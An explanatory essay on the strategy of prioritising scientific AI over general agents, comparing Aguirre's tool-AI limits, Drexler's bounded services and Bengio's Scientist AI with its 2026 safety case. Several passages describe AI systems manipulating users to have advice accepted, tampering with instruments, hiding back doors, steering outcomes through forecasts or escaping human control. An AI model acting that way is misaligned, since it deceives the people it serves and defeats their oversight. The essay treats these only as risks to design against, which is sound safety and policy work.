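# Steering AI towards scientific research before general agents, as a safety strategy

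## What would it mean to put science first on purpose?

Putting science first on purpose would mean using AI to speed up research on disease, energy and materials before anyone builds a system that can do most human work on its own. Supporters think this order would be safer because it would give people time to understand AI better and to set up institutions to govern it. Some supporters would build the general system afterwards, while others would put off that decision, perhaps for good.

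In a science-first ordering, AI greatly speeds up scientific research before any AI can do most human work on its own. In a generality-first ordering, broadly capable agents arrive first and the research gains follow from them. Either could come about without anyone intending it. If protein structure had been an easy problem for machines and language a very hard one, the world might have got a science-first ordering by luck, and a person who expected that would have been making a forecast. Pursuing that ordering as a strategy requires some developer, funder or government to build, pay for or forbid something that it otherwise would not, because without that change general agents would come first.

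Demis Hassabis has described both the plan and how it failed. He co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought, and was chief executive of Google DeepMind until August 2026, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese retrospective on the company. Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* reports that in April 2026 he told the interviewer Cleo Abram he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer if the choice had been his. He wanted a slow, collaborative effort, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*, he put the extra time at a decade or even two. Meanwhile the laboratory would have released specialised systems that gave the public cures, energy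 sources and materials.

Hassabis partly blames a technical surprise for what happened instead. He and his colleagues thought machines would need one to three more breakthroughs before they could handle language and abstract concepts. But the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, was enough without another breakthrough when developers combined it with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. His account suggests that the order he wanted rested partly on a wrong forecast.

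DeepMind's motto was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Read literally, that puts general intelligence first. Hassabis's plan amounted to working on some of the "everything else" earlier.

### Narrow or general, tool or agent

The term "general agent" combines two properties, generality and agency. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Agency is the degree to which it pursues goals through its own actions, as opposed to answering questions. A system can have a lot of one and very little of the other, but writers on this subject often contrast "narrow tools" with "general agents" as if these were the only options.

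*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives a workable test of generality. Developers train a narrow system for one task or a small family of tasks, and have to retrain it for anything else. A general-purpose system also does things that nobody trained it for, and can pick up new tasks while in use. Generality depends on the range of what a system can do, and the training task can be a poor guide to that range. A language model learns through the single task of predicting text, but doing that well takes so many different skills that the resulting system is general.

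Agency is harder to define. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, defines an AI agent more strictly, as a system that makes plans, adapts over many steps with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files or handing tasks to other agents. A looser usage is also common. *Don't Make Models Guess* (2026), a paper on security rules for agents, notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to language models that choose when to use software tools. By that definition, a chatbot that chooses to run a web search is already an agent, so a promise to "hold back agents" could mean very different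 things depending on who makes it.

Four examples fill the four combinations.

| | People act on what it produces | It acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold | A bidding bot in an online auction |
| **General** | A chatbot that only answers questions | A general coding agent, such as Claude Code |

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is the standard example of a specialised research system, meaning an AI built for one scientific task or field. Fortune (2026) reported that it has predicted over 200 million structures and that more than 3 million researchers use it. AlphaFold returns a structure, and a biologist decides what to do with it. Aguirre estimates that its training compute, the total arithmetic used to train it, was about a hundred-thousandth of that for GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of 2023.

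A chatbot that only answers questions is general but is not an agent. It can discuss tax law and organic chemistry, but it cannot file a tax return or order reagents. Aguirre's example of the reverse is a bidding bot, which places bids without asking anyone and can do nothing else. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is both general and an agent. It is meant for programming, but *Don't Make Models Guess* classes it as general-purpose because it edits files, runs commands and reaches the internet, which together cover much of what people do with a computer.

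Tool AI is the usual name for the safer part of this table. It gives people information or does bounded tasks under their control, and does not pursue its own goals. AlphaFold and the chatbot that answers questions both qualify, so Tool AI does not have to be narrow. A bidding bot under tight limits arguably qualifies too.

Both Aguirre and *The Singapore Consensus* treat a system's capability at its tasks as a third property that matters. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a future self-driving car that drives better than any human. The car would be very capable and would act by itself, but the risk of people losing control of it would be negligible because it could only drive. Narrowness therefore reduces some risks even when a system keeps its agency, but it doesn't remove them all. Aguirre would regulate even a passive expert virology system more tightly than its narrowness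 suggests, presumably because the danger may lie with the person using it.

A developer can limit a system's breadth and its agency separately. Bengio and colleagues list three options: narrow what the system knows, restrict what it can do, or shorten how far ahead it can plan. Their own proposal, Scientist AI, keeps the breadth but gives up agency, explaining data and estimating probabilities without having goals. Hassabis's string of AlphaFolds gives up breadth, and gets low agency with little extra effort. An objection to one plan may therefore not apply to the other. If narrow systems turn out to be poor at research, the AlphaFold plan is in trouble but Scientist AI is barely affected. If broad question-answering systems easily become agents, that is mainly a problem for Scientist AI.

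### Is AI research one of the sciences?

"Science" is ambiguous here too. AI for biology, physics or medicine produces knowledge about cells, particles or patients, and a new cancer drug does not bring general agents any closer. Such knowledge also usually takes a long time to have practical effects. According to Fortune, Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off that applies AlphaFold to drug discovery, was still doing preclinical work on its cancer drugs in February 2026 and hoped to reach clinical trials by the end of the year.

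Using AI to automate AI research is different because it may produce the agent that the strategy is supposed to delay. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the leading laboratories' published safety plans already track this ability as potentially dangerous. It also estimates that if automation made AI development thirty times faster, people might need to spend thirty times as many hours on review, or more, to keep up.

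Putting science first would mean spending more and moving faster in fields like medicine, but in AI it would mean speeding up safety research while other work waits. Leaving AI off the list of sciences to accelerate would exclude that safety research too. Bengio and colleagues name three uses for their Scientist AI: helping human scientists in fields such as healthcare, checking the actions that other AI systems propose, and helping researchers build smarter AI more safely. The last use is itself AI research. Speeding up only the safety work is difficult because the same automated researcher can also do the AI research that is supposed to wait.

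### Who could steer, and how hard

Developers, funders and governments could change the order. Developers choose what to train and release. Funders, such as investors, philanthropists and public research agencies, choose which work gets money. Governments can also fund research, and only they can make a choice binding on everyone within their borders.

The mildest form of steering is to increase funding for science systems, including scientific data, specialised models and the laboratory capacity to test the models' predictions. Any of the three actors can do this immediately without anyone's permission. But it does not slow the development of general agents, so it changes which kind of system arrives first only if the science systems were close enough behind for the extra money to close the gap.

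A stronger form is for developers to voluntarily refrain from building or releasing general agents, which funders can encourage by attaching conditions to their money. Hassabis's wish to keep AI in the laboratory is an example, but his own company's history shows how a competitor's launch can end such restraint. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, DeepMind had equivalent systems, according to Financial Express. Whatever DeepMind's reasons for keeping them in the laboratory, Google then declared an internal emergency, and Hassabis ended up in charge of all its AI, including the consumer products he had not worked on before, as Clubic recounts.

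The strongest form is a ban on general agents, which only governments can impose. Aguirre's version combines legal caps on computing power with strict liability and licensing, with lighter rules for systems that are weak, narrow or passive. Such a ban delays general agents but doesn't by itself advance science, so a government that wanted science to come first would probably have to fund research as well.

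Advocates do not always say how strong a version of this policy they want. Bengio and colleagues urge researchers, developers and policymakers to favour the safer path, but they also design Scientist AI to serve as a check on general agents in case that appeal fails.

### The default in late 2026

If nobody steers, leading companies build general agents first and treat science mostly as an application of them. Bengio and colleagues described the companies' focus on generalist agents in early 2025, and the shift has gone further since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the successor to the 2025 agenda, reports that the deployment of increasingly autonomous agents rose sharply during 2025 and kept rising into early 2026. It also reports that revenue from frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, grew by over 400% in a year. Hassabis aims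 to build what Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) calls "the ultimate tool for science", but he still puts intelligence first and everything else second in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He told Mint that he now expects AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five he gave earlier in 2026. If he is right, specialised systems have very little time to deliver their results first.

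One of the four difficulties in reversing this order is that general models may do the research better. A specialised system needs somebody to pick the problem and assemble the data, while a general one can read the literature, write its own analysis code and use AlphaFold as one of many tools. Machines learned language easily, which is a reason not to assume that general ability will come late.

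Research systems may also turn into general agents on their own. Aguirre, who favours tools, concedes that pushing hard on any one of capability, generality or autonomy tends to raise the other two. He thinks it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

Specialised research systems also lack a market as large as the one for AI that replaces workers. As Aguirre describes the AI companies' thinking, an individual will not pay thousands of dollars a year for productivity tools, but an employer will pay that much for a system that replaces the individual's labour. Labour costs make up a large share of the roughly $100 trillion world economy, so even a small part of that market is worth trillions a year.

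Rivals may not hold back, either. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that AGI is arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, with states competing too, and that he worries about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories. Unlike a grant for a protein model, a company's decision to keep its general agents in the laboratory depends on what competitors do. If they carry on, general agents will still arrive first.

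## Which narrow or bounded systems have been proposed instead of general agents?

Two proposals describe in detail what people could build instead of general agents. Aguirre would forbid only AI that combines breadth, high capability and independence, and would build tools that lack at least one of those properties. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, would divide the work among many AI services with bounded tasks, so that nobody needs a single agent with long-run goals. Both proposals allow very powerful AI, including systems whose knowledge covers nearly every subject, as well as narrow systems like AlphaFold.

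### Three properties that are dangerous together

Aguirre sorts AI systems by their autonomy (roughly what other writers call agency), generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). The initials spell AGI, and he reserves the term "full AGI" for a system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts, a standard no single person meets.

He thinks the danger lies in the combination because it would let software replace people outright. A system that lacks one of the properties still needs people to act on its answers if it is passive, handle what it cannot if it is narrow, or correct its mistakes if it is weak.

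He also argues that people could not control a system that far exceeded them on all three counts. It would be like running a company whose staff all work a hundred times faster than the boss. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the theory of control systems, which holds that a controller needs as many adjustable settings as the thing it controls has ways to vary. He admits that the formal results are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics. They also apply mainly to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond all human expertise. For a system that merely matches the best experts, his argument depends on the prediction that it would soon do AI research well enough to produce a much stronger system.

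Aguirre would permit systems that lack at least one of three properties (autonomy, generality and skill), under rules that tighten as a system gains more of them. The safest systems have only one. A bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is skilled. Systems with two properties are more useful but riskier. A self-driving car is skilled and autonomous but narrow. An "oracle", which only answers questions, can be skilled and general as long as it stays passive. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous if its abilities are modest. Developers of such systems would face ordinary liability, paying for harm only when they were at fault, while developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay even if they had not been careless.

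These properties come in degrees, and Aguirre would prohibit only full AGI and superintelligence. He would license and supervise the level below, "expert-competitive" AI, which does most tasks at expert level with significant but limited autonomy. A general coding agent such as Claude Code could therefore be legal under his scheme, although he wants enormous care with any system close to full AGI.

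### Composite systems and control as a number

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, describes how to build a general system without building a general agent. Developers would connect several AI components and some ordinary software into a system whose workings people can follow. Some components might be black boxes, whose inner workings nobody can see, but none would come close to AGI by itself. Only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. The components might work faster if they exchanged information in a form people couldn't read, but the proposal gives up that speed to keep the system understandable. The chapter acknowledges that this may take more engineering than training one giant network, and the proposal relies on legal limits on computing power to make the giant network less practical.

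A developer might also combine breadth and depth in a single component, for example by spending half of a fixed training budget on a general model and the other half on training it to superhuman skill in a few tasks. The result would be a specialist that still has near-human general ability.

Aguirre wants people to keep meaningful control of these systems. People must take a central part in what a system does and must not hand it the key decisions. Where a system does act by itself, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of some event, together with a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures of this kind, such as the mean time between failures. By this standard, a developer would have to state how often trouble should occur and justify that estimate, not just report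 that testers saw none.

The best reason would be a mathematical proof that a program has some property, for instance that a human can shut it down. Steve Omohundro, Max Tegmark, Bengio and others have explored this idea. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI-powered proof software will extend the method to more complex programs, such as the software wrapper around a model, and even to AI itself. This is the least finished part of his plan. Proving that a wrapper blocks every forbidden command is possible, but proving that the permitted commands are harmless is much harder. Until such guarantees exist, his demand, read strictly, would rule out many of the autonomous systems that companies already sell.

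Cures would come later on this path. Keep the Future Human accepts this as "a real cost" but argues that people would lose surprisingly little overall, because good tools would multiply what the world's existing biologists and nuclear physicists can do. Aguirre cites Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody trained a bigger one. Webb was talking about growth, though, and did not estimate how long cures would be delayed.

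The main argument for accepting the delay is that waiting unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than rushing. If people wait when they could have built AGI safely, they can still build it later, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. If they rush and it was not safe, they may not get another chance. New treatments would also be of little use in a world that unstable AI had pushed into war or collapse. Waiting does preserve the option to build AGI, but "almost everyone" leaves out the people who die during the wait, and their loss is permanent too. How long a wait is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the extra time would reduce that chance. If people did nothing useful with the time, waiting would delay the benefits without reducing the risk.

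### Many services instead of one agent

Aguirre names Drexler as one of the researchers who developed the idea of a composite system. Drexler wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute between 2016 and 2018, several years before ChatGPT, in response to a common picture of the future in which progress leads to one self-improving agent that can do everything. He starts instead from what people want AI to do, such as translate a text, drive them across town or design a spacecraft. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Complicated services use simpler ones. He calls the full collection "comprehensive AI services", and it includes the service of developing new services.

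The collection is general because it can develop new services. When somebody needs a task done that no existing service can do, the development services build one that can. General intelligence, on this view, is an open-ended ability to produce new capabilities, and it does not have to belong to any single system.

Drexler's example of a safe service is language translation. The system takes in a text, returns a translation, and is then finished. Deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve the translation, but the system would still not need a plan to change the world. Drexler therefore limits the system's task but not its knowledge. He also accepts agents as products if they are stable and their jobs have limits, but he sees no need for an agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals.

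AI research looks like the hardest case for this view, because accounts of rapid AI progress usually involve an agent improving itself.

1. If AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can take over the tasks of AI research, since those are human tasks too.
2. AI research consists of separate tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them calls for a system that can do everything.
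3. Separate tools can therefore do the work, and each improved tool helps to build the next.
4. AI technology then improves itself, at a pace with no obvious limit, although no single system in the process does.

Packing all these abilities into one agent would make the engineering harder, and Drexler sees no gain in performance to justify it.

He also gives reasons to expect that the tools would stick to their tasks. Developers can keep learning separate from use by releasing a fixed version, collecting experience from thousands of copies, and then training and testing the next version centrally. They can also train for efficiency as well as quality, which penalises computation spent on anything other than the task. The point about efficiency is weaker than it looks, because the same training will favour modelling the world and planning ahead if these help a system to do its task.

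Drexler argues that people can oversee fast research without slowing it down if they stay outside the research loop. Taking part in every step causes delays, but people outside the loop can set the aims and judge the results, or monitor where information and computing power go and intervene when something looks wrong. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* estimates how review hours grow with the pace of development, and its estimate suggests that monitoring from outside would still take a lot of work. Drexler expects AI critics and monitors to do much of it.

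He recommends that developers keep to the services approach, which he says they were already taking in 2019, because safety advice is easier to follow when it does not hold them back. He does not call for a ban on AGI agents. He expects somebody to build them anyway unless others actively prevent it, and he grants that good services would make building them easier. But he hopes that by the time such agents appear, people will already have very capable AI for advice, for security and for working out how to control the agents.

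The descriptive half of his case is now less accurate, because the leading companies went on to build general models and then general agents. A developer who followed his advice today would have to change course, which removes much of the advantage he claimed for it. He has a partial defence, because he defines a service by what it does, not by what is inside it, so a general model that does one bounded job at a time can still provide one.

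### A drug-discovery programme under both schemes

Drexler tests his approach on biomedical research. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, fill the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments, because its instructions do not rule these things out. Drexler replies that nobody has to give all of cancer research to one system, because it consists of very different jobs, and laws and institutions already put people in charge of several of them.

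Suppose a team wants a drug that blocks a protein certain tumours need to grow. Under either scheme, the programme could run like this.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | A general model summarises the literature and suggests proteins | Which protein to pursue, and how much to spend |
| Finding the shape | AlphaFold predicts the protein's structure | Whether to trust the prediction |
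| Designing molecules | One program proposes molecules, and others estimate how well they bind and how toxic they are | Which few to make |
| Laboratory tests | A robot makes and tests the chosen molecules | Which experiments the robot may run, and when to stop |
| Trials in patients | Models suggest trial designs and look for side effects in the data | Regulators, doctors and patients decide whether to go ahead |

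Aguirre would check each system for his three properties: autonomy, breadth and skill. The literature model has breadth and skill, so it has to stay passive. It could recommend a protein, for example, but not order chemicals. AlphaFold and the molecule programs are skilled but narrow. The robot acts by itself within a very small range, so its maker would have to give the team a numerical estimate of its risk. The maker might claim that the robot will make an unapproved compound less than once in a million runs, and support this with a proof that a short checking program stops every order that is not on the list. Aguirre would also restrict what developers may release, because a program that designs drugs can help somebody design a poison, and anyone who can modify a freely released program can probably remove its safeguards.

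Drexler would use more than one system for some of these jobs. One service would draft the research plan, and an independent one would check it for flaws and harms. Another model, which predicts people's objections, would flag the steps that most need the team's attention.

Drexler would also be careful about how developers train the system that gives advice. If training rewards the system whenever its advice leads to a successful drug, the system will learn to oversell, because a plan that the team rejects cannot succeed. This training rewards something like P(*A*) × E[*V* | *A*], where *A* is the event that the team follows the advice and *V* is the value of the result. The system can raise P(*A*) by being persuasive. Drexler would reward only E[*V* | *A*], the expected value of the result if the team follows the advice, so the system would gain nothing by manipulating the team.

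If the toxicity program turned out to be unreliable for this family of molecules, the team in the services model would request a better one from a development service. That service would gather data and train several candidates, other services would try to make them fail, and the team would release a fixed version of the best one. Aguirre could accept this too, as long as the new program was narrow and people approved it. Drexler and Aguirre would disagree once the development services began to improve one another. Drexler would let this happen quickly while people watched from outside, but Aguirre would forbid AI that can improve itself without people because he fears runaway self-improvement.

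Neither Drexler nor Aguirre wants a single system that receives the goal "cure this cancer" and then picks the targets, hires laboratories, raises money and revises its own plans. Drexler considers this design risky, with no clear technical advantage, but his scheme would not make it illegal. Aguirre's stricter rules would prohibit the system if it could do nearly all intellectual work at the level of top experts. An autonomous system that could do only pharmacology would count as narrow and might be legal, since its maker could apply for a licence by showing that the system's limits hold.

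### Does a general model that only answers questions count?

A general model that only answers questions does no work on its own, so it is compatible with putting scientific research before general agents. Aguirre and Drexler would both allow it. Aguirre expects passive oracles to be hugely useful. Drexler accepts any breadth of knowledge in a system with a bounded task, such as answering one question.

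The difficulty is keeping the model passive. In a table of abilities that AI still lacked in early 2025, Aguirre noted that developers can turn a language model into an agent with a software wrapper. He gave a 90% chance that human-level agency would come from combining models with known techniques. To resist this, he suggests that developers could train a model to be deliberately poor at planning, or train an oracle to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the model less useful to the drug team, whose most useful question may be which experiment to run next.

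Drexler says the line between oracle and agent can blur because an oracle can also affect the world through the people who take its advice. Rewarding an oracle only for how good its advice would be if followed, and not for whether people follow it, removes one motive for manipulation. But he admits that developers competing for users may still favour systems that give pleasing answers over more helpful ones.

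A general question-answering model therefore counts as science-first only while someone controls how people use it. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with the skill can add a wrapper that turns it into an agent. The developer's promise to build only an oracle then covers only its own product.

### Is a composite of narrow services itself a general agent?

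For Aguirre, the answer depends on autonomy, because his composite is general and capable by design and so must not also be autonomous. In the drug programme, people connect the stages. If a scheduling program connected them instead, the components would stay the same, but the whole system would plan and act with little oversight, making it an agent even by the strict definition in *The Singapore Consensus*. Aguirre would also apply his limit on operating speed to connected networks as one system, making it harder for a developer to evade the rules by splitting a large agent into small parts.

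Drexler discusses the question at much greater length because he is answering an argument from decision theory. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some numerical score, called a utility function. Drexler thinks there is an extraordinarily weak case for assuming, as many people in AI safety did, that a system made up of such maximisers would itself behave as one large maximiser with its own goal.

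The theorem is easy to satisfy. A program that never acts satisfies it, and so does a program that acts only once, because it has no chance to be inconsistent. There is no standard way to combine several agents' scores into one. The parts of a composite system may work against each other, as when one service proposes designs and another criticizes them, and a client can consult either one separately. A program that always gives the same output for the same input cannot bargain with other programs over a shared plan.

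These arguments show that a composite need not be an agent, but they don't rule out that a particular composite is one, and Drexler does not claim that they do. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He accepts that services could combine to behave like a single AGI, possibly by accident, much as evolution produced powerful agents from simpler creatures. He calls for more research on the conditions under which this would happen.

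Much depends on which decisions people keep. Drexler expects machines to take over decisions where speed matters, but he expects leaders to keep strategic ones, because these seldom have to be instant and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a list of excellent options. In the drug programme, the decision to begin human trials is slow, and people must make it by law. The choice of the next laboratory test is small and recurs often, so the team will be tempted to accept whatever the software suggests and eventually to stop checking. If the programme turned into an agent, the change would probably start with these choices.

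Drexler's services model restricts AI much less than Aguirre's proposal does, even with people making every important decision. Aguirre would keep general systems at roughly human level and allow superhuman ability only in narrow or passive ones. Drexler intends his services to match the breadth of AGI, so that together they could eventually do any human task on request, at a superhuman level. His model would delay the single independent agent, but it would not prioritize science over other work.

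## How would Bengio's Scientist AI work, and would it stay free of goals?

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and 2018 Turing Award winner, proposes Scientist AI, a question-answering system, as an alternative to general agents. He and his colleagues make a serious argument that training would not give the system goals of its own, but the argument depends on assumptions they have yet to test. Bengio said in 2026 that he plans to build an agent from Scientist AI.

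The proposal restricts agency but not generality, so a single system could know as much about medicine, law and physics as any agent, as long as it only answers questions.

### What the design removes

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a tendency to favour some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and reasoning). They claim that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. For example, a conscious but paralysed person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has almost no way to act on the world.

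Scientist AI keeps the intelligence of an agent but restricts its actions and goals. It can only return a probability, and its training should leave it with no preference about what happens next. Removing one part of agency would be enough in theory, but agency comes in degrees, so the design restricts two parts in case one restriction partly fails.

By their definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program has one because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs has none if it learns only to match its data, but it acquires one if its developer artificially gives one category twice the weight of another. A language model trained only to predict human text also has no goals in this sense, though it will imitate a person with goals if the prompt describes one. Developers usually then add goals by training it to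 follow instructions and win approval. Scientist AI is supposed to model the world itself, and human writing is one of the things it would have to explain.

### From theories to probabilities

The 2025 design combines a world model, which generates theories (cause-and-effect explanations of the data), with an inference machine, a neural network that uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues separate the two because it usually takes much less information to describe how something works than to work out the consequences. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing Go well takes a large network. Once the world model has good theories, it can also generate as many practice examples for the inference machine as computing power allows.

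The system weighs its theories by Bayes' rule. Each theory *T* starts with a prior probability, which halves for every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so simpler theories have higher priors. The system multiplies this prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that the theory assigns to the observed data *D*. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one, which gives each theory's posterior probability, P(*T* | *D*).

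To answer a question *x*, the system averages the probabilities that the theories give to an answer *y*, using the posterior as weights. This average is the posterior predictive:

P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*), summed over all theories *T*.

Suppose a team wants to know whether doubling the dose of a drug would damage patients' livers. Under Theory A, the drug does not affect the liver. Under Theory B, a by-product of the drug builds up in the liver. Theory B takes two more bits to write down, so its prior is a quarter as large as Theory A's. A few blood tests from an early trial were slightly abnormal, which Theory B explains better.

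| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of the trial results | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Posterior | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Probability of liver damage at double the dose | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The posterior predictive is 0.57 × 0.02 + 0.43 × 0.60, or about 27%. A system that picked the likelier theory and ignored the other would put the risk at 2%. If the team stops anything with a risk above 5%, it would block the higher dose based on the average but allow it based on the likelier theory alone. Ordinary training doesn't discourage the overconfident answer, because a network that puts all its probability on one of several equally good explanations scores as well as one that spreads its probability across them.

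Nobody can list every possible theory, so the system would have to approximate this sum. Bengio and colleagues would use methods such as GFlowNets, which train a neural network to generate each candidate with probability proportional to a score. Here the candidates are theories, and the score is a theory's prior times its likelihood. Researchers have used these methods to generate causal theories from data, but as of the 2025 paper they had done so only in particular domains, with theories short enough for networks far smaller than frontier models to handle.

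### Choosing experiments by what they would teach

The same probabilities can show which experiment to run next. A useful experiment is one whose result should reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. The measure of that uncertainty is entropy, *H*, which is zero when one theory is certain and one bit when two theories are equally likely. The expected information from an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

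expected information = *H*(*T*) − E[*H*(*T* | result)].

In the liver example, an animal study in which both theories predict a 10% chance of damage would not help the team tell which theory is true. A test on human liver cells would be much better if Theory A predicted a 5% chance of damage and Theory B a 90% chance. This test would cut the uncertainty from 0.99 bits to an average of 0.37, and either result would raise one theory's probability to about 93%.

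The system can't score every possible experiment, so the design adds a network that proposes informative ones. To train it, the system samples an experiment, draws a theory from the posterior, simulates a result under that theory and calculates how informative the result would be. A second network learns to estimate an experiment's average informativeness, which avoids repeating the simulations. People run the proposed experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle starts again.

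The network that proposes experiments still optimises a score, but that score comes from simulations. A reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for real discoveries could gain by tampering with the instruments or acquiring more laboratories. Neither would raise a simulated score, although the network might still propose an experiment that interferes with the source of the information. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such experiments from the allowed set and use another copy of Scientist AI to screen out dangerous or unethical ones.

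### Safeguards against hidden goals

If training rewarded long-run accuracy, even a system that only answers questions could score better by using its influence on readers to make the world easier to predict. The main safeguard is to isolate the training objective from the world. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and training changes only its internal parameters, so an answer that altered events outside the computer would not improve its score.

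The training objective should also have a unique optimum. If two answers to a question scored equally well, a hidden process inside the network could choose between them to further a goal without lowering the score. The posterior gives one correct probability for each question, except for questions that assume something impossible. Answering those requires dividing zero by zero, so any answer fits, and the system has to reject such questions.

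Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, as when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on it. Bengio and colleagues would therefore let users ask counterfactual queries about a world where the answer has no effect, for instance because somebody deletes it unread. The drawback is that the answer describes a slightly different world from the one in which people act on it. A second copy of the system could judge whether releasing the answer would do harm.

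The system would also have no persistent memory. It would treat each question as if it were the first and always give the same answer to the same question, so it could not carry a plan from one conversation to the next. However, an operator could give it a memory by feeding old answers into new questions, so this safeguard depends on the operator. The counterfactual wording does too, but the fixed data and the unique optimum are part of the training.

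### Three uses, and what the guardrail concedes

As a research tool, Scientist AI would alternate between developing theories and testing them with experiments. Developers could also use it to train smaller models specialized in a single science, so many fields might not need the whole system.

As a guardrail on agents, Scientist AI would have to apply safety rules that are usually open to interpretation. It would consider the plausible readings of a rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks it, and block the action if that probability was too high. Until it exists, Bengio and colleagues would adapt ordinary language models for this job.

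Scientist AI could also help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. Bengio and his coauthors do not want an untrusted agent to do this research, since it could hide back doors in the code it writes. They suggest that people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a hostile one.

Only the research tool clearly fits a strategy of steering AI towards scientific research before general agents. The guardrail is useful only if somebody builds agents. A company that added it to its existing products might make them safer, but general agents would still have come first. The work on safe successors could even end in a superintelligent agent.

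### The 2026 safety case

In July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, released a mathematical safety case for the part that answers questions, now called the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) first proposes changing the format of the training data. Most text records what somebody claimed, which may be false, so software would rewrite it as a "communication act", for example that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Direct measurements, proofs and computed results would get a separate, factual form.

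When someone makes a claim, the Predictor would also have to estimate whether it is true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why the person made it. The Predictor could attribute the flat-earth page to its writers' false beliefs, since that explanation fits the rest of the data better. Users would put their questions in the factual form and get an estimate about the world, whereas a language model imitates what a person might say.

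This only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report everything its internal workings represent as true. A component called the Explainer has to write out the statements behind an answer, and the Predictor gives each one a probability, but knowledge that the network cannot put into words could stay hidden. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claimed that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The 2026 paper is more cautious about trusting confident answers, because some will be overconfident after any finite amount of training.

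The safety argument depends on consequence-invariant training, Bengio and colleagues' term for training that never favours one version of the Predictor over another because of the effects its answers would have. The Predictor may learn to forecast consequences, but it gets no reward for causing them. Formally, if two futures are equally likely in advance and nothing in the past distinguishes them, swapping them should not change the training.

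They illustrate the idea with a point that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to published forecasts. A predictor that treats the two directions alike cannot steer the point to +5 from both sides of zero, because if it steers the point to +5 from one side, it must steer it to −5 from the other. It could still hold the point at zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has.

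The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the odds of some chosen harm by more than a set limit, even though a guardrail withholds any answer that looks too risky. At every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Training starts from a random network. Bengio and colleagues group the possible starting networks by their loss, which measures how far a network's answers are from the ideal posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If one network in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply the share by a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 100% and offer no protection.

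The proof is only a few lines long. The result depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small, and the argument that they are is informal.

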